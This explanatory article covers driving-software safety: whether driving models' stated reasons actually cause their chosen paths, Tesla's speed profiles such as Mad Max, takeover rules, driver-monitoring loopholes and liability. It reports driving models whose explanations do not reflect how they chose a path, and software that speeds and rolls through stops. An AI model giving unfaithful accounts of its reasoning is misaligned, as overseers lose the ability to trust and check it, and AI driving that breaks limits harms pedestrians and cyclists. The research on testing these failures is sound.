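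Consistency is weaker than faithfulness, which requires the stated reason to reflect how the model chose its path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo models on 200 driving scenes, before and after reinforcement learning. The later model's paths were often closer to the human driver's even when its reasons had stayed the same or got worse. This suggests that the improvement in paths came partly from something other than better reasons, though the sample was small and a human annotator judged the reasons.

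The most direct test is to change the reason and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They kept the images the same and edited the model's own text, for instance by deleting it or by turning "nudge left" into "nudge right". Since a model may react to any change of wording, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

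effect of an edit = shift in path after the edit − shift in path after the paraphrase

For comparison, the researchers measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. They also checked how often an unedited path ended up on the side the model had named.

| Model | Shift when reason deleted (cm) | Shift when decision rewritten (cm) | Shift when cameras blanked (cm) | Path ended on the stated side |
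|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 67 | 26 | 258 | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 22 | 48 | 324 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1 | 64 | 328 | 71 of 155 |
| ORION | 18 | −2 | 241 | Too few cases |

Removing the text shifted the paths of AutoVLA and ORION more than reversing its meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5's path did change with the meaning, but its largest shift was only 19 percent of the shift from blanking the cameras. The shifts are averages over the whole path, and ORION ran on a different set of scenes.

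An explanation that matches AutoVLA's path may not be the reason for that path. The path nearly always matched the decision stated in the model's text, but rewriting that decision moved the path only a little. The text and the path probably both follow from the images, so they agree without one causing the other.

The poor directional results for the Alpamayo models may be partly due to the test, which is based on where the path ends. These models often describe small nudges around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left as described can still end up on the "wrong" side if it then returns to its lane or the road bends right. Blanking every camera is also an extreme comparison. A shift of 64 centimetres is small next to the 328 centimetres from blanking the cameras, but it could nearly double a 0.8-metre gap to a cyclist.

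Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that the models had named as reasons, such as a stopped truck, from 425 sets of images. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, so the text does depend on the scene. But the new path did not always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left", but its path stayed almost the same.

There is some evidence for a closer link between the stated reason and the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites an experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor input of Alpamayo-R1. The path deviated 5.3 times as much when the stated reason changed as when it did not. However, a disturbance strong enough to change the reason could also change the path directly, so this result cannot show that the changed reason caused the larger deviation. It does support using the reasons as a warning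 signal. Even if the reason does not cause the path, a monitor in the car could compare the two and react when they disagree. It would not detect a dangerous path that came with a matching reason.

Foutter and colleagues try to train a driving model to be faithful, meaning that its stated reasoning matches how it chooses a path. Their critic, Pinocchio, checks five links, including whether the description fits the images and whether the path fits the justification. Training with Pinocchio improved their faithfulness score by 4 percent over one other method and 18 percent over another. In scenes artificially edited to include rare events, the model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading alternative. They acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still choose its path in a way its stated reasoning doesn't describe.

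### Courtesy, bad habits and updates

Software that learns from human driving can pick up courtesies that a rulebook would probably miss. Elluswamy shows one Tesla waiting for the last of a group of chickens to cross and another backing away from geese that had settled on the road, neither of which required anyone to write a rule about birds. The same ability could help a car recognise that a cyclist is about to move around a drain cover, or that an old man at the kerb needs more time. Company videos show what a system can do at its best, not how often it does it, but few engineers would want to write rules for all of these cases by hand.

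Testers can also assess a car's behaviour without understanding its network, as regulators do when they license human drivers. They can put a car behind a hundred cyclists and measure every gap as it passes, then repeat the pass in a simulator with a child, a cargo bike or an oncoming truck. For many purposes, a measured gap is better evidence than a weight in a cost function, because it includes the effects of errors in detection and prediction. But nobody can test every situation, and with an explicit rule an engineer can at least work out what the planner will do in an untested case.

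The habits recorded in the driving data are a more serious problem. Human drivers pass too closely, roll through stops and treat pedestrians unequally, and a network will learn these habits unless someone recognises them as faults. Filters and penalties can remove a habit, as with Tesla's rolling stops, but Tesla acted under pressure from regulators. When a car gives a cyclist too little room and the driver is satisfied, the data contains no comparable sign of a fault.

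An update can also change the gap without anyone announcing it. Elluswamy describes a Tesla that got too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, until the driver intervened. When engineers replayed the scene with newer software, it gave the pedestrian more room. Retraining can equally narrow the gap in other situations, and an outsider would have to measure the same manoeuvre before and after the update to notice.

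## Driving styles the owner can select

Owners can usually adjust some of their car's driving behaviour from a menu, though they cannot retrain the network that drives it. The common settings control how far the car stays behind the vehicle ahead, how fast it goes relative to the speed limit, and how readily it changes lanes. Some makers combine these settings into driving profiles that range from calm to aggressive.

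### From separate settings to profiles

Tesla owners used to choose the following distance directly, according to Singh, in *Tesla to Add New ‘Hurry’ Mode to FSD Driving Profiles*. In 2021 Tesla introduced three profiles that determined both this distance and how aggressively the car manoeuvred. Owners could still set a speed offset, which an older edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, describes as a percentage above the detected limit. Version 14 of the software, released in October 2025, replaced the offset with a choice of five profiles. The American edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes them roughly as follows:

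- Sloth drives under the speed limit.
- Chill keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lanes.
- Standard drives at "normal speed" and matches the flow of traffic.
- Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- Mad Max drives faster than Hurry and changes lanes more often still.

The manual gives no speeds in miles per hour. The car also takes account of posted limits, the speed of nearby vehicles and past data from other Teslas, so one profile can produce different speeds on two roads with the same limit.

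European owners have different options. The Netherlands provisionally approved the system in April 2026, the first EU country to do so, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Authorized to Test Supervised Self-Driving Software in Belgium* (2026). The Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* has no profiles. The owner sets the maximum speed as a percentage above the speed limit, and the car may drive more slowly.

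Kia's cruise control can imitate how its owner drives. Kia's *Based on driving style* explains that it learns how much distance the owner keeps, how hard they accelerate and how quickly they react, but only while they are driving without cruise control. The owner can also adjust the style by hand. Hyundai, Kia's sister company, lets the owner set the same three things separately, according to Hyundai's *Smart Cruise Control settings*.

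| | Tesla, United States | Tesla, Netherlands | Kia cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Depends on the profile | Maximum set as a percentage above the limit | Set by the driver |
| Following distance | No separate setting | No separate setting | Learned or set by hand |
| Lane changes | Depend on the profile | No setting for how often | Left to the driver |

Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks and SUVs, offers three driving styles called Mild, Medium and Spicy. Spicy leaves smaller gaps and steers more quickly during lane changes, according to EVDances' *Rivian Launches Expanded Hands-Free Driving*.

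### What the manuals disclose about risk

In *Warning road conditions ahead*, Kia warns that driving fast and too close may result in a serious collision, and tells owners always to set a speed under the posted limit. It also disclaims responsibility for any traffic violation or accident the driver causes. Kia adds that the learning function may not copy unsafe habits such as rapid acceleration, but doesn't explain how it separates unsafe habits from acceptable ones.

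Tesla's American manual warns that the driver must stay attentive, but its descriptions of the profiles do not mention risk. An owner who switches from Standard to Hurry learns that the car will go faster, but has to work out what that means for crash risk. The Dutch manual reminds owners that they are responsible for the car's speed. It also lists specific dangers of pressing the accelerator while the system is driving, such as that the car may not brake for obstacles or give way to pedestrians. It has no such list for setting a higher speed offset.

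Neither company estimates how much any setting changes the chance of a crash or the injuries it would cause.

### What no owner can change

No carmaker appears to let owners choose how sure the software must be before it brakes for a possible pedestrian, how much room it leaves a cyclist, or how it weighs an occupant's risk against the risk to someone outside. Owners can influence some of these things indirectly. For example, a Tesla in the Sloth profile has more time to stop for a child than one in Mad Max. The manual does not mention whether a more aggressive profile also leaves cyclists less room.

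Profiles also combine behaviors that an owner may not want together. In the United States, no Tesla profile offers frequent lane changes without speeding. Kia's learning function copies only distance, acceleration and reaction speed, so a driver who always slows down near cyclists cannot teach the car to do the same.

The maker can also change what a profile does after the sale without renaming it. When Tesla released version 14.2.1, a Teslarati writer found that Hurry now seemed to go no more than 10 mph over the limit on highways, and that switching down to it from Mad Max made the car brake abruptly.

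### The "Mad Max" profile

Tesla first offered a Mad Max mode in 2018, before "Full Self-Driving" was available, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* describes a beta test that Tesla ended after a public outcry. But Cristovao's *Tesla introducing Autopilot driving styles with 'FSD Profiles'* still listed Mad Max among Tesla's lane-change settings in 2021, so Tesla may never have withdrawn it completely.

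At a Tesla event in 2019, Musk said that merging in the more aggressive modes carried "a slight chance of a fender bender", though not of a serious accident. Musk described the risk more openly than the current manual does. Owners would be able to choose whether to accept that chance, and Musk said accepting it was the only way to get through Los Angeles traffic. But a fender bender usually involves a second driver, who would not be offered the choice.

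Mad Max returned in October 2025 as a full driving profile. In release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, Tesla said the profile would drive faster and change lanes more often than Hurry, and that "the more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." Elluswamy suggested that the mode was meant for the most tedious driving conditions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at FSD Mad Max mode’s killer feature*. Tesla also reposted a message praising the car for weaving through traffic and recommending the mode to anyone running late.

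Owners soon posted evidence of speeding. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* describes a video of a Tesla doing 84 mph in a 65 mph zone. Sawyer Merritt, who posted it, said the mode would not go above 85. Others reported cars rolling through stop signs, the behaviour that led to Tesla's 2022 recall. These posts show that the profile can behave this way, but not how often it does.

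On 24 October 2025, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information about Mad Max mode (Shepardson, *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*). The agency added that the human at the wheel is fully responsible for driving the car and obeying traffic law. NHTSA sent Tesla a formal letter that December as part of the investigation into traffic violations. It asked about red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railroad crossings, but did not mention speeding or driving profiles. No recall or public finding about Mad Max appears to have followed.

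In January 2026, Tesla changed the default profile from Standard to the more cautious Sloth and defined all five profiles in the manual for the first time, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). The new default protects other people only until the owner picks a faster profile, because the car remembers that choice for the next drive.

Tesla still offers the Mad Max profile, at least in North America. A Mexican edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* available in August 2026 lists it. When version 14 reached Australia in June, the menu ranged only from Sloth to Hurry, according to the car website The Driven. Mad Max does not always exceed the speed limit. In January, Teslarati posted a video of a car using the profile to drive at 32 mph in a 35 mph zone.

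### What a faster setting does

A moving car's kinetic energy is the energy that its brakes, or a collision, must absorb. It grows with the square of the speed, so going from 65 to 85 mph raises it by 71 percent:

(85 / 65)² = 1.71

The distance the car needs to stop also grows faster than its speed. If t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration, then

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

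Suppose a car starts braking after a delay of 1.5 seconds and then slows at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. It needs 104 metres to stop from 65 mph and 160 metres from 85 mph. If a stationary truck is 104 metres ahead, the slower car just stops in time, while the faster one hits the truck at about 63 mph.

Teslas also speed in settings other than Mad Max. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026) describes a car in Quebec that reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The writer had chosen the Standard profile, though the dashcam video does not show this. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in a road-safety group's tests around Brussels, the system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and attempted prohibited passes of cyclists. *Tesla FSD* (Machnig,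 2026) reports that the car recognised the 30 km/h zones but often drove at 44 km/h.

The same assumptions give these results for all three cases:

| Limit and actual speed | Extra kinetic energy | Stopping distance at each speed | Speed of the faster car where the slower one stops | Time saved per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and 85 mph | 71% | 104 and 160 m | 63 mph | 8 seconds |
| 50 and 78 km/h | 143% | 35 and 66 m | 76 km/h | 26 seconds |
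| 30 and 44 km/h | 115% | 17 and 29 m | 44 km/h | 38 seconds |

In the 30 km/h zone, the faster car has not yet begun to brake when it reaches the point where the slower one stops. Software can react faster than a person, but even with a delay of only half a second, the car doing 44 km/h would hit a child at 37 km/h at the point where a car obeying the limit would have stopped.

The occupants get all the time saved, about two minutes on a ten-mile highway trip at 85 mph instead of 65. They also bear some of the added risk, especially on a highway, where they could hit a truck or a barrier. People in other vehicles bear some of it too. In a 30 km/h zone, most of the added risk of injury falls on pedestrians and cyclists, who didn't choose the car or its setting.

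These figures cover only what happens once something is in the way. More frequent lane changes probably make a collision more likely, since each one depends on the software detecting every nearby vehicle and on other drivers reacting sensibly. Tesla does not appear to have published crash rates by profile, which would show how much this matters.

### Copying human drivers

A defender of the Mad Max driving style can point out that many people already speed and weave through traffic, and that the supervising driver can slow the car at any time.

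The first argument is somewhat persuasive at moderate speeds. Even after getting the ticket, Electrek's writer thought a car should be able to exceed the limit within reason, because nobody wants it to do exactly 50 km/h while everyone else does 60. The writer wanted Tesla to bring back the speed offset and would have set it to 15 km/h. That setting would probably have avoided the ticket, but a car has 69 percent more kinetic energy at 65 km/h than at 50, almost the same increase as going from 65 to 85 mph.

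The need to keep up with traffic can justify Standard, which Tesla describes as matching the flow, but not Mad Max, which Tesla designed to be faster than Hurry. Mad Max copies a particular kind of driver, and it lets people use that style who would never drive that way themselves. It might still reduce risk if it replaced an impatient human who would have driven just as fast and paid less attention, but nobody can tell without crash data for each profile.

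As the second argument says, the driver has real control. The driver can cancel the system by pressing the brake, or select a calmer profile by rolling a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. When police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, the driver said, "I wasn't driving." The police replied that driver assistance does not replace the driver, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*.

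But Tesla has made that responsibility harder to carry out. American owners can no longer set a maximum speed in advance, so they have to notice each time the car goes too fast. Electrek's writer had switched the system on less than two minutes before the police stop. A Teslarati writer who uses the system for over 72 percent of their driving constantly adjusts the profile and still worries about tickets in the Standard profile.

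In August 2026 Elluswamy called a maximum-speed control "an anti pattern", a programmers' term for a common solution that does more harm than good. He said Tesla would instead get better at learning each user's "implied preferences". One owner replied that Tesla should then accept liability for speeding tickets. A more serious problem is that the car would learn only from the person inside it. If that person is happy to drive past a school at 44 km/h, the car won't learn from them that the parents outside object.

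A driver who selects Tesla's Mad Max style shares responsibility for what the car then does. But Tesla chose the speeds and how often the car changes lanes, and promoted the style to people in a hurry. It could have limited what the software imitates, as Kia does. Kia warns owners that its cruise control may not copy their unsafe habits.

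## Handing control back to the driver

Every driving profile on a Level 2 car relies on a human to step in when the software fails. Whether that works depends partly on the driver and partly on engineers' earlier choices about when the system hands back control, how much warning it gives, and how strictly it checks that the driver is watching the road. Handing back control later makes the system more useful but leaves the driver less time to react, and people outside the car share the risk if the driver reacts too slowly.

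### Warnings at Level 2 and Level 3

Europe and many other countries approve driver assistance under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN body for vehicle standards. A Level 2 system must "aim to detect" when it is reaching its limits and tell the driver. But if a maker convinces the approval authority that the car is still safe, it may declare some limits that the system cannot detect. The driver may therefore have to take over without warning, for example when the software has not recognised a stopped car ahead.

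At Level 2, the warnings with fixed times concern the driver's attention, not hazards on the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away, so the system has to alert the driver when they need to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the times for this takeover request on motorways, at speeds up to 130 km/h.

| | Level 2: the driver looks away | Level 3: the system needs the driver |
|---|---|---|
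| First warning | After 5 seconds at the latest | As soon as the system detects a fault or an unexpected event |
| Stronger warning | Within 3 more seconds | Within 4 seconds |
| Demand to take control | Within 5 more seconds | Already made in the first warning |
| Car begins to stop | Within 10 seconds of the stronger warning | No sooner than 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure |

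The Level 2 times are upper limits. A driver can look away for 18 seconds before the car has to begin stopping, and at 100 km/h it covers 500 metres in that time. At Level 3, the system must keep driving for at least 10 seconds, and it also switches off any film or game on the car's screens. If nobody takes over, the car puts on its hazard lights and stops, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

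At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at that rate of braking. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. If the car holds its speed while waiting for the driver, the request must come more than half a kilometre ahead. Unexpected roadworks may come into view much later than that, and the system must then handle them until the driver is ready.

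A longer wait gives the driver more time to take over but keeps the software driving in conditions it may handle badly. With a shorter wait, more cars would stop on the motorway, where drivers behind could hit them. Regulation 157 reduces this danger by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

The driver of a Level 3 car may watch a film but not sleep. The car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warnings it issues a takeover request.

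Regulators have loosened the hands-on rules for Level 2. The original Regulation 171 requires a warning after 5 seconds without hands on the wheel, or 10 if the driver is watching the road. A later amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), lets some systems skip this warning and start manoeuvres themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a further proposal that would allow this beyond motorways but also strengthen driver monitoring. China's delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to fix safety problems. Norway objected that the proposal might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The working group still sent it to a vote in June 2026.

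### How long people need

Most people can take the wheel within ten seconds, but they may not drive well that soon. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph in non-urgent conditions. The median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds.

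In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. Drivers were faster in an emergency and slower when holding a phone or tablet. But a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is happening. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Their steering settled better when the car handed over control at a predictable time than when it did so because they had looked away.

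Simulator studies cannot establish how long the car should wait for the driver to take over. Participants know they are in a test and probably expect a takeover request, unlike a commuter who has already made two hundred uneventful trips.

In a field study, researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent ten people a Volvo with a Level 2 system for four weeks. By the end, the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start (Reagan et al., 2021). Morando and colleagues (2021), also at MIT, studied 290 occasions on which Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot, the company's simpler Level 2 system. The drivers looked away from the road more before they switched it off than afterwards.

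Ten Volvo drivers are a small sample, and people may switch automation on when the road is easy and they would have looked around anyway. The direction of the effect is still fairly clear, since NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites several other studies with similar results. Better software may make the problem worse. According to Regulation 171, the better a system works, the more its driver will trust it and the less they will supervise it.

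### Watching the driver

Cars check a driver's attention in two main ways. A sensor in the steering column can detect whether the driver is turning the wheel slightly, which suggests a hand is on it. A camera facing the driver can estimate where their head and eyes are pointing. Software starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road and sounds an alert when the timer runs out.

The details of that timer mattered in a crash in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024. A Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary Honda at 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of at most 0.4 seconds each. BlueCruise gave an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted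 the timer. A driver could therefore avoid alerts indefinitely by glancing at the road for 0.2 seconds after every 4.9 seconds of looking away, which would mean watching the road only 4 percent of the time.

Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol, driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and probably using a phone. The camera classified her as looking at the road. When NTSB investigators had a test driver in a similar car look at a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the system classified the driver as looking through the windscreen.

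Ford drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles by the autumn of 2026, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. Two crashes therefore show how supervision can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

A stricter timer, the obvious remedy, would also produce more alerts for drivers who are paying attention. In a study the IIHS reported in 2024, 14 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot for a month received 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles. For roughly half of the warnings, the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to register. Drivers usually nudged the wheel within about three seconds, which silenced the warning whether or not they were watching the road. Too many alerts can thus train people simply to silence them, and irritated owners may bypass the sensor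 altogether.

Engineers can soften this trade-off by adding up short glances away from the road over a longer period, as the NTSB wants Ford to do. Suppose a car also gave an alert whenever the driver had looked away for 10 of the last 30 seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash, so this alert would have come at least five seconds before it. The alert might not have saved the Honda's driver, though, because the Ford had already given alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Slowing the car may work better than another alert for a driver who keeps looking away.

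### Tesla and phones

Tesla loosened its warnings in late 2025. An owner with version 14 of "Full Self-Driving" noticed that the car no longer warned them when they looked at a phone, and asked whether texting was now allowed. Musk replied on 4 December, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", as Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive* reports. Texting at the wheel remained illegal in almost every American state, and Tesla's Model Y manual told drivers not to use phones with Autopilot on, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla did not take on liability in return, according to the full title of CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025).

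Adjusting alerts to the traffic is reasonable in principle, since looking away for two seconds is less dangerous on an empty road than on a crowded street. But the car has to assess the traffic with the same software that the driver is supposed to supervise. If that software fails to detect a stopped truck, it may also treat the road as clear enough for the driver to read a message.

In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, asked the transport secretary what regulators would do about Tesla drivers who slept at the wheel. His letter cited an NBC News investigation that had found 43 videos of drivers apparently asleep or distracted, 17 of them from that year. The count does not measure how common sleeping at the wheel is. Some owners had fooled the camera that monitors drivers with sunglasses, dolls' heads or photographs of themselves, according to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker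 demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's attention checks.

Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encouraged drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". A drowsy person may well be safer with the software than without it. But the message prompts people to start supervising the software when they are least able to, and it may lead them to keep driving instead of stopping to rest.

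Tesla's advertising to older people raises a similar problem. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a company video of a 93-year-old who uses the system to visit family. The system gives such drivers independence, but a lawyer quoted in the article notes that slow reactions or poor sight also make someone "a poor backup for the software". In the Netherlands, drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on. This training can teach them how to supervise the system, but it can't make their reactions faster.

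### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the human nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009 and left them to deal with a situation they did not understand. The Tempe crash also fits the pattern, since the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and prosecutors never charged Uber.

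One reply is that a warned driver has accepted the task of supervising the system. Drivers get the warning to watch the road in the manual and again in the car, and anyone unwilling to supervise can drive without the system. The San Antonio crash gives this reply some support. The driver ahead of the Ford noticed the stationary Honda and changed lanes, and the NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver had enough opportunity to do the same. Sometimes the driver is plainly the cause. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that a Tesla driver whose car crashed into a Texas home and killed a 76-year-old woman had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator.

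But drivers can accept only the risks they know about. Ford designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a stationary vehicle unless its sensors had previously detected that vehicle moving. Both Fords were travelling faster than that. The manual gave general warnings about the system's limits but did not mention this one. Ford chose this design to avoid needless braking for signs and bridges, but it left drivers to handle a rare and deadly hazard after many miles in which they had not needed to intervene.

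Consenting to monitor the car also doesn't make a driver able to do it. The NTSB points to decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation for long periods. The maker knows that many drivers who sincerely promise to keep watching will fail. The people in the stationary cars had not made any such promise.

The NTSB's findings avoid the worst of what Elish describes. The agency named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash, but it listed the system's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio and Ford's poor control of speed as one in Philadelphia. It addressed its recommendations to Ford and the government. This seems right, because blaming one party doesn't require blaming the other less. The driver was wrong to keep looking at the screen, but Ford should have expected that some drivers would.

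Elish's argument is strongest when the human had no realistic chance to intervene. NHTSA is examining whether drivers had that chance in the Teslas that ran red lights.

### Who is liable

At Level 2, the driver is generally responsible for traffic offences and crashes, however much of the driving the software does. This applies to the owners in TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*. The maker can also be liable for a defective product or inadequate warnings, and in 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The driver's duty is clear from the start, but an injured person usually has to sue to establish the maker's liability.

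Some makers have promised to take more responsibility at Level 3. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever its cars drove autonomously, though Volvo has not sold such a car to private buyers. Mercedes said in 2022 that it would accept legal responsibility while Drive Pilot was driving. Such promises are clear during an uneventful journey, but it is less clear how they apply in the seconds after a takeover request, when the system is still in control and the driver has a duty to respond.

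The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 wrote the division into British law. While an approved self-driving car's system is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", not a driver. They cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light, but they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and roadworthiness. A company answers to the regulator for the car's driving, which must meet a legal safety standard. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from the maker.

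The immunity ends if the user-in-charge ignores a takeover request until the time allowed runs out. This gives people a reason to respond. But responsibility passes to them at a fixed moment, and the drivers in Merat's simulator needed more than half a minute to steer steadily again. Courts will have to decide how much to expect of someone who takes the wheel in time but drives badly for the next 20 seconds.

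The British government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The immunity will not cover Level 2, so someone supervising driver assistance in Britain will still legally be the driver.

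## What owners, crash victims and investigators can find out

To divide blame between a driver and a carmaker, a court needs to know what the software detected, what it did and when it warned the driver. A cyclist may want to know how much room a certain model usually leaves. People can look for answers in the software, the car's behaviour, its records or the maker's explanations, but few have access to all four.

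### Reading the software

The maker's engineers can read the source code, the settings and the training data. Nearly everyone else needs permission or a legal order, because makers treat this material as a trade secret. American and EU law protect information that has commercial value because it is secret, as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A braking threshold can qualify even though it affects the safety of people who never bought the car, because a rival could save months of testing by copying it.

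Investigators can find out more. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash disclosed the software's changing classifications, its one-second pause and its limit on braking, which is more than the public knows about almost any car on sale. European approval authorities also receive technical files from makers, but don't necessarily publish them. The Dutch file on Tesla's driver assistance is sealed, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

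In the United States, an injured person can sue and use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. A judge can order the maker to show its code to the other side's experts, usually on condition that they keep it confidential. An expert may therefore learn how a company set a threshold but be unable to tell the next victim's lawyer. A new product liability directive will give EU courts a similar power in cases about products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a maker refuses to disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker can prove otherwise.

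An expert could work out how a car would pass a cyclist by reading the code of a planner like the Munich one, but would have to test a learned system in a simulator.

### Testing the car from outside

Testers don't need the maker's consent to put a car on a closed track with a dummy. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of cars sold in Europe, and the IIHS in the United States both test automatic emergency braking this way. Their ratings mainly reward a car for avoiding a collision or slowing down before one, so buyers learn little from them about how much room the car leaves a cyclist.

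Governments are also starting to examine software much as they examine learner drivers. According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on self-driving cars, British officials have adapted the driving examiners' framework for this purpose. The Dutch authority is considering comparing the software with drivers good enough to train as examiners.

Measuring a passing distance is fairly simple. Suppose that a car passes a dummy cyclist 25 times, with an average gap of 1.2 metres and a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The margin of error for the average is

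1.96 × 20 / √25 ≈ 8 centimetres

so the car's true average is probably between 1.12 and 1.28 metres. Rare close passes are much harder to rule out. If a car never comes within a metre in 100 passes, it could still do so in up to 3 percent of them. In a fleet that passes a million cyclists a year, that would be as many as 30,000 close passes.

A braking threshold is harder to measure, because a car that fails to brake for a dummy may have a poor detector or a high threshold. Testers can separate the two by also recording how often the car brakes for something harmless, such as a large paper bag. Suppose that two cars produce these results:

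| | Brakes for the dummy | Brakes for the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 98% | 10% |
| Car B | 90% | 2% |

Psychologists analyse such results with signal detection theory. It assumes that the strength of the evidence varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, with one curve for dummies and another for bags. If z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the area below it, then

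discrimination = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

threshold = −½ × (z(hits) + z(false alarms))

Both cars have a discrimination of 3.34, so they distinguish dummies from bags equally well. The threshold is −0.39 for car A and +0.39 for car B, which means that car B needs stronger evidence before it brakes. If both makers had set their thresholds by weighing losses, and expected to meet people equally often, car B's maker would have counted a needless stop about 13 times as heavily, relative to a missed person, as car A's maker did. (The ratio is e raised to the power of 3.34 × 0.77.)

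The figure of 13 describes how the cars behave, and neither maker necessarily chose it. It also depends on the bell curves and on how closely a paper bag resembles the things that cause false alarms on real roads. Still, testers could compare two brands this way without seeing any code. They would have to repeat the trials after each major software update and for each driving profile.

Cyclists can use a distance sensor on the bicycle to measure how closely cars pass them. But they usually can't tell whether software or a human was steering, so they can't attribute a close pass to a particular system.

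### What the car records

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. American rules have long required at least five seconds of speed, accelerator and brake readings, taken twice a second. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that raises this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second. None of these readings shows what the software detected. Investigators of the Tempe crash would not have learned from such a recorder alone that the software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg.

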